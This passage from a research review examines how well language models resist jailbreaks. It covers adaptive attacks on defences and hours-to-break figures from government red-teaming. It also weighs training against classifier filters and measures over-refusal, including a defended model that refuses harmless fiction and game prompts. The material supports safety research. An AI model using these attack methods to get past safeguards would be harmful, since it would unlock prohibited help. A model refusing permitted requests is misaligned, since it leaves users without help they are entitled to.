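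Knowing how a defence works helps the attacker, but isn't always necessary. Against MELON, the attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence's design, and 95% when the attacker knew it fully.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks does not generalise, but they make an exception for training that searches for new attacks as the model changes. In work on images, such training has produced real robustness, though only to the kinds of attack included in the search. Nasr and colleagues didn't test continuous adversarial training or self-play, which both search this way. Hu and colleagues' inpainting attack has since defeated continuous training and MixAT on most requests. Outsiders have not yet tested self-play as thoroughly.

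More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest. In each of a selected set of scenarios, at least one person succeeded, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. That comparison favours the people, because a success by any one of hundreds counted. In OpenAI's later contest, the automated attacker GPT-Red did far better than human red-teamers, so a test that relies only on people may now also be too weak.

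The study did not measure how hard each defence was to break. The attackers had plenty of computing power and sometimes had information that outsiders lack, such as a filter's confidence score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't secure by cryptographers' standards if it can be broken with a day of computing on a cluster. But a company that can monitor and ban its users has reason to care whether an attack takes a day or a minute.

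### How long deployed models hold out

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, does record how much effort its attacks take. Its red team looks for universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all harmful requests in a domain. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Davies (2025) reported that the team had broken every model it had tried. One model took about ten minutes because an already public attack worked on it. Another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the second model took 40 times as much expert effort as the first.

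More recently, OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-5.5, the safety report published with the model, that the institute developed a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak drew prohibited answers to every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks with tools. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but the institute could not check the final version because of a configuration problem.

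The institute tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds and found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. According to OpenAI, some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing exploits, and did not seem to reduce the model's abilities. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

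An outsider would probably have needed longer, because the institute's testers could read the exact policy, the monitoring model's reasoning and the classifiers' verdict on each attempt. But there are far more outsiders, and they can keep trying for as long as the model is on the market.

The expert time needed to find a jailbreak can also fall suddenly. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated search that got past Anthropic's classifiers in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. Once a program can generate universal jailbreaks, attackers need much less expert time but more computing and queries.

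### What training achieved and what the filters achieved

These times are for whole systems, in which training is only one layer of defense. Separate classifiers monitor the conversation or the model's internal states and block harmful exchanges. The company can also review, restrict or ban an account. A system may therefore resist attack well even if training has done little to make the model itself robust.

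This seems to have happened with GPT-5.5 in biology. OpenAI reports that persistent experts could jailbreak the model itself, but that a separate reasoning classifier identified the serious cases. In the final configuration, the safeguards blocked every serious jailbreak the testers had found and verified.

For GPT-5.6, one experiment puts numbers on the layers. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks:

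| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking off | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, blocking on | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, blocking on, after further fixes | 0% |

With blocking off, the model solved about as many tasks without the jailbreak as with it, so nearly all the protection seems to have come from blocking rather than the model's own refusals. The jailbreak tax was under 1%, so the attacker lost almost nothing in quality. The last row is a fixed test of one attack that OpenAI had already studied, and human experts at the institute kept finding others within hours. Spending a lot of compute on a search for attacks is weak evidence that no easy one exists.

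OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the same division of labour. It credits GPT-5.6's improvement to the system around the model, and says OpenAI invested further in the model layer for the next model, GPT-6 Astra. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions.

The main evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which tests the models without classifiers or other outside safeguards. Each figure is the share of attack prompts that the model refused:

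| Type of request | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The comparison favors Astra because attacker models wrote these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Suppose two models each fail on 20% of all possible attacks, but their weaknesses are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the attacks that beat the first model, the first will refuse none of them and the second will refuse 80%. Real models share many weaknesses, which reduces the bias, but the older models' low scores still result partly from how OpenAI chose the prompts.

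Half of the prompts in each row came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. OpenAI doesn't give separate results for that half, but we can calculate a minimum. If Astra refused a share $r$ of all the prompts, it refused at least $2r-1$ of the new attacker's, even if it refused all of the prompts from the attacker that had supplied training data. The minimum is 96.4% for severe biology and 83% for cybersecurity. Astra's resistance therefore extended to a new attacker, though that attacker may have used familiar methods and did not tailor its prompts to Astra.

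A second test used attackers that could question the model over many turns and adapt to its answers. OpenAI says these attackers were quite different from the ones in training. The model got credit only if it gave no unsafe help in any attempt the attacker's budget allowed. Astra did better than earlier models on this test, whereas GPT-5.6 had shown no gain over GPT-5.5 on a similar one. This is the best evidence so far that training alone can improve a frontier model's resistance to unfamiliar, adaptive jailbreaks. However, a team of experts with weeks to study one model can do more than change approach within a conversation.

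Tests of Astra's whole system had mixed results. Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which cover both how much prohibited help a jailbreak unlocks and how much ability the model loses. OpenAI's own searches, which could use the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, did find new jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits. The company added defences against them. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested one protected configuration with requests it thought the system should refuse. Astra refused 82.9% of them, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

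As of late October 2026, the AI Security Institute's blog listed no jailbreak test of Astra, so there is no Astra figure to compare with the six hours for GPT-5.5.

For Claude models, the results are measured in attempts rather than hours. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 discussed earlier, used 7,826 harmful requests and found that even the strongest attack succeeded in fewer than 9% of attempts.

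Here too it can be unclear which layer a test measures. Anthropic describes Fable 5's protections against cyber misuse as classifiers that accompany the model. SecurityWeek reports that in sensitive areas, including cybersecurity and biology, Fable 5 hands over to the less capable Opus 4.8. A harmful answer from the product might therefore come from Opus 4.8. SecurityWeek also reports that, soon after the launch, Anthropic rejected a claim that someone had jailbroken Fable 5. Such a claim alone doesn't show which model answered or whether the classifiers failed.

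In an older test, Nasr and colleagues got past Model Armor, Google's filter, more than 90% of the time when it protected Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tested how well the filter stops prompt injections, so the result doesn't show how well later Gemini models resist jailbreaks.

### Why some domains are harder to break

On one model, the institute's team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies attributes the difference to companies having worked hardest on blocking a narrow set of biological requests. The model's general intelligence can't explain the gap, because the model was the same in both cases.

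Comparisons between models also suggest that intelligence matters little to robustness. In a contest with the company Gray Swan, robustness rose only slightly with scores on the GPQA science questions. The summary of Davies's talk gives an $R^2$ of 0.097, so differences in these scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Robustness also differed between providers, with some of the latest models taking about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours.

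If investment explains the gap, the gap is evidence against the idea that safety training teaches a general ability. A model that had learned to recognize disguised requests in biology should have resisted the same disguises elsewhere. But much of the investment may have gone into classifiers that cover only biology. In that case, the gap reflects where the company put its filters and is little evidence of what the model learned.

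Several other explanations fit the same numbers. Biological misuse is a narrow field with a distinctive vocabulary, so requests may be easier to recognise. The testers may also have set a higher standard there, since a recipe has to be accurate over many steps, while a single abusive message is easy to judge. A company may also be more cautious in biology and refuse more borderline questions.

Investment can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI has also invested heavily in cybersecurity, where its defences did worse. On difficult test sets, GPT-5.6's monitors caught 94.8% of the biological material they should have flagged but only 80.6% of the cybersecurity material, according to OpenAI. Astra's refusal rate was also lowest for cybersecurity, even though older models had refused those attacks most reliably and this was the only field in which OpenAI rated Astra's abilities as critical.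 Finding a flaw in software looks much the same whether someone means to repair it or exploit it, which makes the field hard for any defence.

By contrast, Astra without any filters refused 98.3% of severe requests involving violence, about the same rate as in biology. This would be strong evidence of transfer between domains if the robustness training had left violence out, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it did.

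### Hours, attempts or a verdict

A model that takes ten minutes to break and one that takes seven hours both fail a yes-or-no test of robustness. That test is right for checking a claim that a defence can't be broken, but it leaves out most of what matters to a company that expects some attacks to succeed and wants to make them rare and hard to carry out.

Suppose that expert time costs $100 an hour and that the developer discovers and blocks each jailbreak after a week. An attacker who wants access for a year needs 52 jailbreaks:

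| Time per jailbreak | Hours per year | Cost per year | Cost per person if 1,000 people share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 9 | $870 | $0.87 |
| 7 hours | 364 | $36,400 | $36.40 |

The stronger model would deter many people who work alone, but a group that shares its jailbreaks would hardly notice the cost. Viruses differ in this respect, because an escape mutation that reduces a virus's fitness does so in every copy. If the developer took a year to block each jailbreak, even a lone attacker would pay only $700, so the protection from training depends on how quickly the developer finds and fixes failures.

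Training and account controls also strengthen each other. Suppose that monitoring flags 2% of failed attempts, and that one flag ends the attacker's access. An attacker who succeeds in 4% of attempts has about a 68% chance of getting through before the first flag. If training cuts the success rate to 0.2%, that chance falls to about 9%. Without monitoring, the same attacker would succeed eventually in either case. (An attacker who can open new accounts freely is close to that position.)

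Hours are still a crude measure, as Davies acknowledges. They depend on the testers' skill and luck, and on whether a public attack happens to work. A single trial is also imprecise. If the chance of finding a jailbreak is the same in every hour, one success after six hours gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 237 hours for the average time. Davies also notes that his team has developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress, so six hours in 2026 may represent a stronger defence than six hours did a year earlier.

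Attempts are easier to count and repeat. Gray Swan tested OpenAI's models for prompt injection with 1,810 attacks from its contests. OpenAI reports that the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at a scenario was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. A curve of success against the number of attempts gives more information than a single rate. But these attacks were ready-made, so the count leaves out the work of inventing them, which may be most of an adaptive attacker's effort.

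Anthropic has published a draft framework, developed with industry partners, for grading jailbreaks by severity, and OpenAI says it is working with others on a common rating system. Grades could distinguish a trick that produces one rude reply from a method that unlocks weeks of skilled work. Under yes-or-no scoring, both count as the same failure.

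## Is the gain real discrimination or only more refusal?

A model that refused every prompt would resist every unseen attack but be useless. Milder over-refusal can also look like broad robustness, because attack success rate measures only responses to harmful requests. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) trained Llama-3-8B against attacks for one round, then tested it on the 250 XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. The model answered 76% of them when its training included ordinary conversations and none when it did not.

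### Moving the threshold or separating the requests

Suppose that a model gives each prompt a harm score and refuses if the score passes a threshold of 1.5. The scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Those of disguised harmful requests follow the same curve with mean 1, so the two groups overlap heavily. Training can then cut attack success in two ways:

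| Model | Mean score of harmful requests | Threshold | Attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Lower threshold | 1 | 0 | 16% | 50% |
| Better separation | 2.5 | 1.5 | 16% | 7% |

A test that uses only harmful requests can't distinguish the last two models. To do that, a tester also needs harmless prompts, and can then calculate the separation between the two groups:

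$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and $F$ is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function $z$ converts a share into standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first two models both have a $d'$ of 1, and the third has a $d'$ of 2.5.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured $d'$ for 13 models under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. More detailed instructions, including what to do when in doubt, made the models refuse more, but the average $d'$ hardly changed, from 2.36 with vague instructions to 2.41 with the most detailed. $d'$ differed far more between models, so discrimination can improve, although the study doesn't show which part of training improves it.

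Across models, heavy refusal is a poor guide to safety. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation ($r=-0.03$) among 21 models between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones. One model, Airavata, refused 41% of the harmless prompts and still complied with 12% of the harmful ones. This is compatible with the example above, where changing one model's refusal threshold trades one kind of error for the other. A model that better separates harmful from harmless prompts makes fewer errors of both kinds, which can hide the trade-off in comparisons between models.

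### Which harmless prompts the models refuse

In tests by Hu and colleagues, the original Llama3-8B answered 66.0% of XSTest's safe prompts. After adversarial training with continuous, latent, distributional or MixAT methods, it answered between 44% and 46%. With circuit breakers it answered 67.2%, but their training data included XSTest. Qwen2.5-14B answered 74.8% of the safe prompts before adversarial training, 54.4% after continuous training, 46.4% after distributional training and 38.8% after MixAT. Llama's MMLU score was almost the same before and after distributional training, so the problem would not have shown up in knowledge tests.

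The drop in compliance may be larger than first reported. Akhondzadeh and colleagues retested the released models and found that distributional training lowered Llama's compliance from 80.0% to 42.4%, a drop of 38 percentage points instead of 20. Both teams tested the same models, so the difference must come from how they generated and judged the answers.

CHASE's defender refused none of 100 ordinary prompts, but those prompts came from Alpaca, which also supplied its harmless training examples. Markasserithodi and colleagues report that the defender answered only 44.4% of XSTest's safe prompts, including only 2 of the 25 set in games or fiction. They give no XSTest score for the original model, so the size of the drop is unknown. They also give no XSTest score for the second and third rounds of training, which brought further but smaller gains against attacks.

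XSTest sorts its safe prompts into ten categories of 25. How refusals vary across these categories gives some idea of which cues each defence learned. The table shows the share of prompts refused in six of the categories. The first three columns are versions of Qwen2.5-14B, and CHASE is based on Llama-3.1-8B. Adversarial self-distillation, the method of Akhondzadeh and colleagues, trains a model under attack to continue its answers as a copy of the model would if the copy saw the request without the attack.

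| Category | Original Qwen | Distributional training | Self-distillation | CHASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 0% | 76% | 92% | 24% |
| Historical events | 0% | 56% | 44% | 32% |
| Homonyms | 8% | 20% | 68% | 56% |
| Figurative language | 4% | 28% | 64% | 76% |
| Safe targets | 4% | 36% | 80% | 72% |
| Games and fiction | 12% | 88% | 92% | 92% |

CHASE's defender answers most questions about definitions and history but refuses nearly everything set in a game or story. Its attacker had relied on fiction and invented personas, so the defender seems to have learned to treat such framings as a warning sign. Markasserithodi and colleagues acknowledge that it responds to the framing and not the user's intent. Its resistance to AutoDAN, PAP and TAP, which use similar framings, is therefore weaker evidence that it recognises disguised harm. The cue is also unreliable, since hand-written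 role-play templates still sometimes worked.

The self-distilled Qwen model reacts to words such as "kill". In one case it called ending a Python process inappropriate, then explained how to do it. The distributionally trained model copes better with homonyms but refuses most requests for definitions. (The comparison with CHASE is rough, because the base models and judges differ.)

Adversarial training can make a model's answers worse as well as make it refuse more. CHASE's defender scored 5.50 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.42 for the original model. Its coding was almost as good, but its answers in mathematics, science and the humanities were much worse.

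### Comparisons at equal compliance

A fair test compares two defences at settings where they answer the same share of harmless prompts. On Llama, continuous and distributional training happened to have identical XSTest scores. The model withstood inpainting on 68% of requests after distributional training, compared with 12% after continuous training, and extra refusal on XSTest can't explain any of that gain.

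Hu and colleagues also varied the number of attack steps and the weight of the training term that keeps the model useful, then plotted resistance to inpainting against XSTest compliance. Distributional training consistently gave a better trade-off than continuous training or MixAT. But when they tuned the distributionally trained model to answer nearly as many harmless prompts as the original model, it was only about as robust as models trained with the earlier methods. In the main comparison, the model trained with continuous training withstood inpainting on 12% of requests, and the one trained with MixAT on 23%. If similar levels apply here, most of distributional training's improvement over the original model's 2% depends on accepting more refusals.

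The curves also cover only inpainting, the attack family used in distributional training. The comparison of effective and ineffective training prompts, also made at equal compliance, is limited to inpainting too.

On Llama, self-distillation gave much more robustness than distributional training at nearly equal compliance. At least one attack worked on 47% of requests after distributional training and on 8% after self-distillation, while XSTest compliance was 42.4% and 44.0%, respectively. Again, the training had included all the attack families in the test. On Qwen, the share of requests on which at least one attack worked fell from 44% to 14%, but XSTest compliance also fell, from 50.0% to 31.2%, so a lower threshold for refusing may account for part of the improvement.

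XSTest can miss over-refusal because its prompts are short and undisguised. A defence that refuses all elaborate role-play might still do well on it. WildJailbreak is more demanding, with harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. Wen and colleagues used it to test versions of MAGIC, their self-play method, and their published rates are enough for a rough estimate of $d'$. The estimate counts every safe response to a harmful prompt as a refusal:

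| Defender's training | Attack success | Harmless prompts answered | Estimated $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.1% | 99.2% | 1.9 |
| Plain requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 1.1 |
| Attacker fine-tuned, then frozen | 12.7% | 91.6% | 2.5 |
| Attacker without special training | 8.0% | 87.6% | 2.6 |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 2.7 |

Training on plain requests cut attack success by more than four fifths but made the model worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. This would not have been visible on XSTest, where that version answered 99.6% of the safe prompts. All three versions trained against an attacker improved discrimination. The full method scored only 0.2 higher than the version trained against a frozen attacker, which is too little to mean much when the calculation assumes bell curves of equal width. On this measure, showing the defender disguised prompts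 mattered much more than letting the attacker keep learning.

### Training on harmless lookalikes

One remedy for a model that learns to refuse whatever looks like an attack is to train it on harmless prompts that look like attacks. Akhondzadeh and colleagues did this for Llama but not for Qwen. Half of Llama's harmless training prompts resembled harmful ones, and none came from XSTest. Llama kept 55% of its original XSTest compliance and Qwen only 37%, although other differences between the two runs could also explain the gap.

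The wording a model learns to use when refusing may matter too. The distributionally trained Qwen model gave 112 flat refusals on XSTest, all of them "Sorry, I can't do that." Training had made this sentence much more probable and other wordings of a refusal less probable. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues supplied the first eight tokens of a harmful answer, the model no longer refused outright and mostly produced broken text. It seems to have learned when to produce one sentence, but little about how to respond once a harmful answer has begun. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that models trained on the reasons for refusing, without a stock refusal statement, answer more of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

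Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, rewarded a model for exploring harmful interpretations in its reasoning and, separately, for giving a safe final answer. They hoped that thinking through the harmful interpretation would make the model better at judging whether to refuse. Their model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 0.930 on an index that combines resistance to PAIR and GCG with compliance on three sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored 0.892. The index is a quadratic mean, which is lenient towards uneven performance, so a model that refused everything would still score 0.71. But a score of 0.930 requires at least 0.85 on both parts, so this small model combined good resistance with little over-refusal.

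The immune system has to avoid attacking the body, which can limit the range of threats it recognizes. Bull and Burnett note that many of the B cells that could develop into broad HIV antibodies have unusually long binding loops, a feature associated with reacting to the body's own molecules. Immune tolerance removes or restrains such cells, so it can eliminate some of the best candidates. Training on harmless prompts that resemble attacks similarly teaches a model not to refuse safe requests, but too many of these prompts could make it less resistant to real attacks.

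### When extra refusal is worth its price

More refusal can be the right choice even if discrimination doesn't improve. Let $p$ be the share of requests that are harmful, and suppose that one harmful answer does as much damage as $K$ wrongful refusals. In the bell-curve example, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

$$t=\frac{d'}{2}+\frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-p}{pK}$$

For the model with a $d'$ of 2.5, if one request in a thousand is harmful, the best thresholds are:

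| Wrongful refusals as bad as one harmful answer | Best threshold | Attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 72% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 11% | 11% |
| 100,000 | −0.6 | 0.1% | 72% |

The last row might suit questions close to pathogen development, and the first might suit requests for rude jokes. Gupta and Tanwisuth similarly suggest using system prompts to set the threshold according to how serious the two errors are relative to each other.

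Markasserithodi and colleagues defend CHASE's refusals of fictional framings as a reasonable trade-off for blocking a common type of attack. They cite a 2023 study in which 98% of the jailbreaks that people had shared used some kind of pretence. They also quote XSTest's developers, who thought it might be worth refusing requests for unsafe content in fictional settings. But the game and fiction prompts that CHASE's defender refused were harmless. The danger of harmful answers supports a low threshold for refusal in a few fields such as biology, but CHASE lowered it for fiction on every subject, so much of the burden falls on novelists and people who play games.

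### Answers between help and refusal

The trade-off is less severe if the model has more choices than answering in full or refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI developed a method that rewards partial answers, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). They give the example of o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse. It answered a technical-sounding question about igniting a firework composition from a distance, but refused a request for the same information in slightly more suspicious wording. Their method judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. During reinforcement learning, the reward is

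$$r=h\times s$$

where $h$ rates how helpful the answer is and $s$ how safe it is, both from 0 to 1. In an invented case, detailed dangerous instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a flat refusal 0.1 and 1, and a general explanation with safe alternatives 0.6 and 1. The rewards are then 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general explanation.

OpenAI compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The one trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe as the other on openly malicious ones. Human reviewers, who saw only prompts about illicit behaviour, found its answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's more helpful in 30%. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, including harmless ones that resembled dangerous ones, the two models were equally safe, but the one trained on safe completions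 scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

OpenAI used the method in GPT-5. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers to the biology prompts, 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, the two models differ in many other ways.

The helpfulness ratings may hide some over-refusal, because responses earn credit for offering safe alternatives. For example, a biologist might ask a legitimate question and get general advice that doesn't answer it. The graders in *Refuse without Refusal* would count that response as a refusal if it withheld the core information. The comparison also used a sample of ordinary ChatGPT prompts on sensitive subjects and didn't test resistance to optimised or adaptive attacks.

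GPT-6 Astra is the most encouraging case among deployed models. OpenAI reports that it improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in both safety and over-refusal. Changing the refusal threshold alone can't improve both, so Astra must either be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or make better use of partial answers, though adversarial training may not be the reason. There is little independent evidence. Gupta and Tanwisuth included Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in their study, but tested each on at most 30 XSTest prompts.
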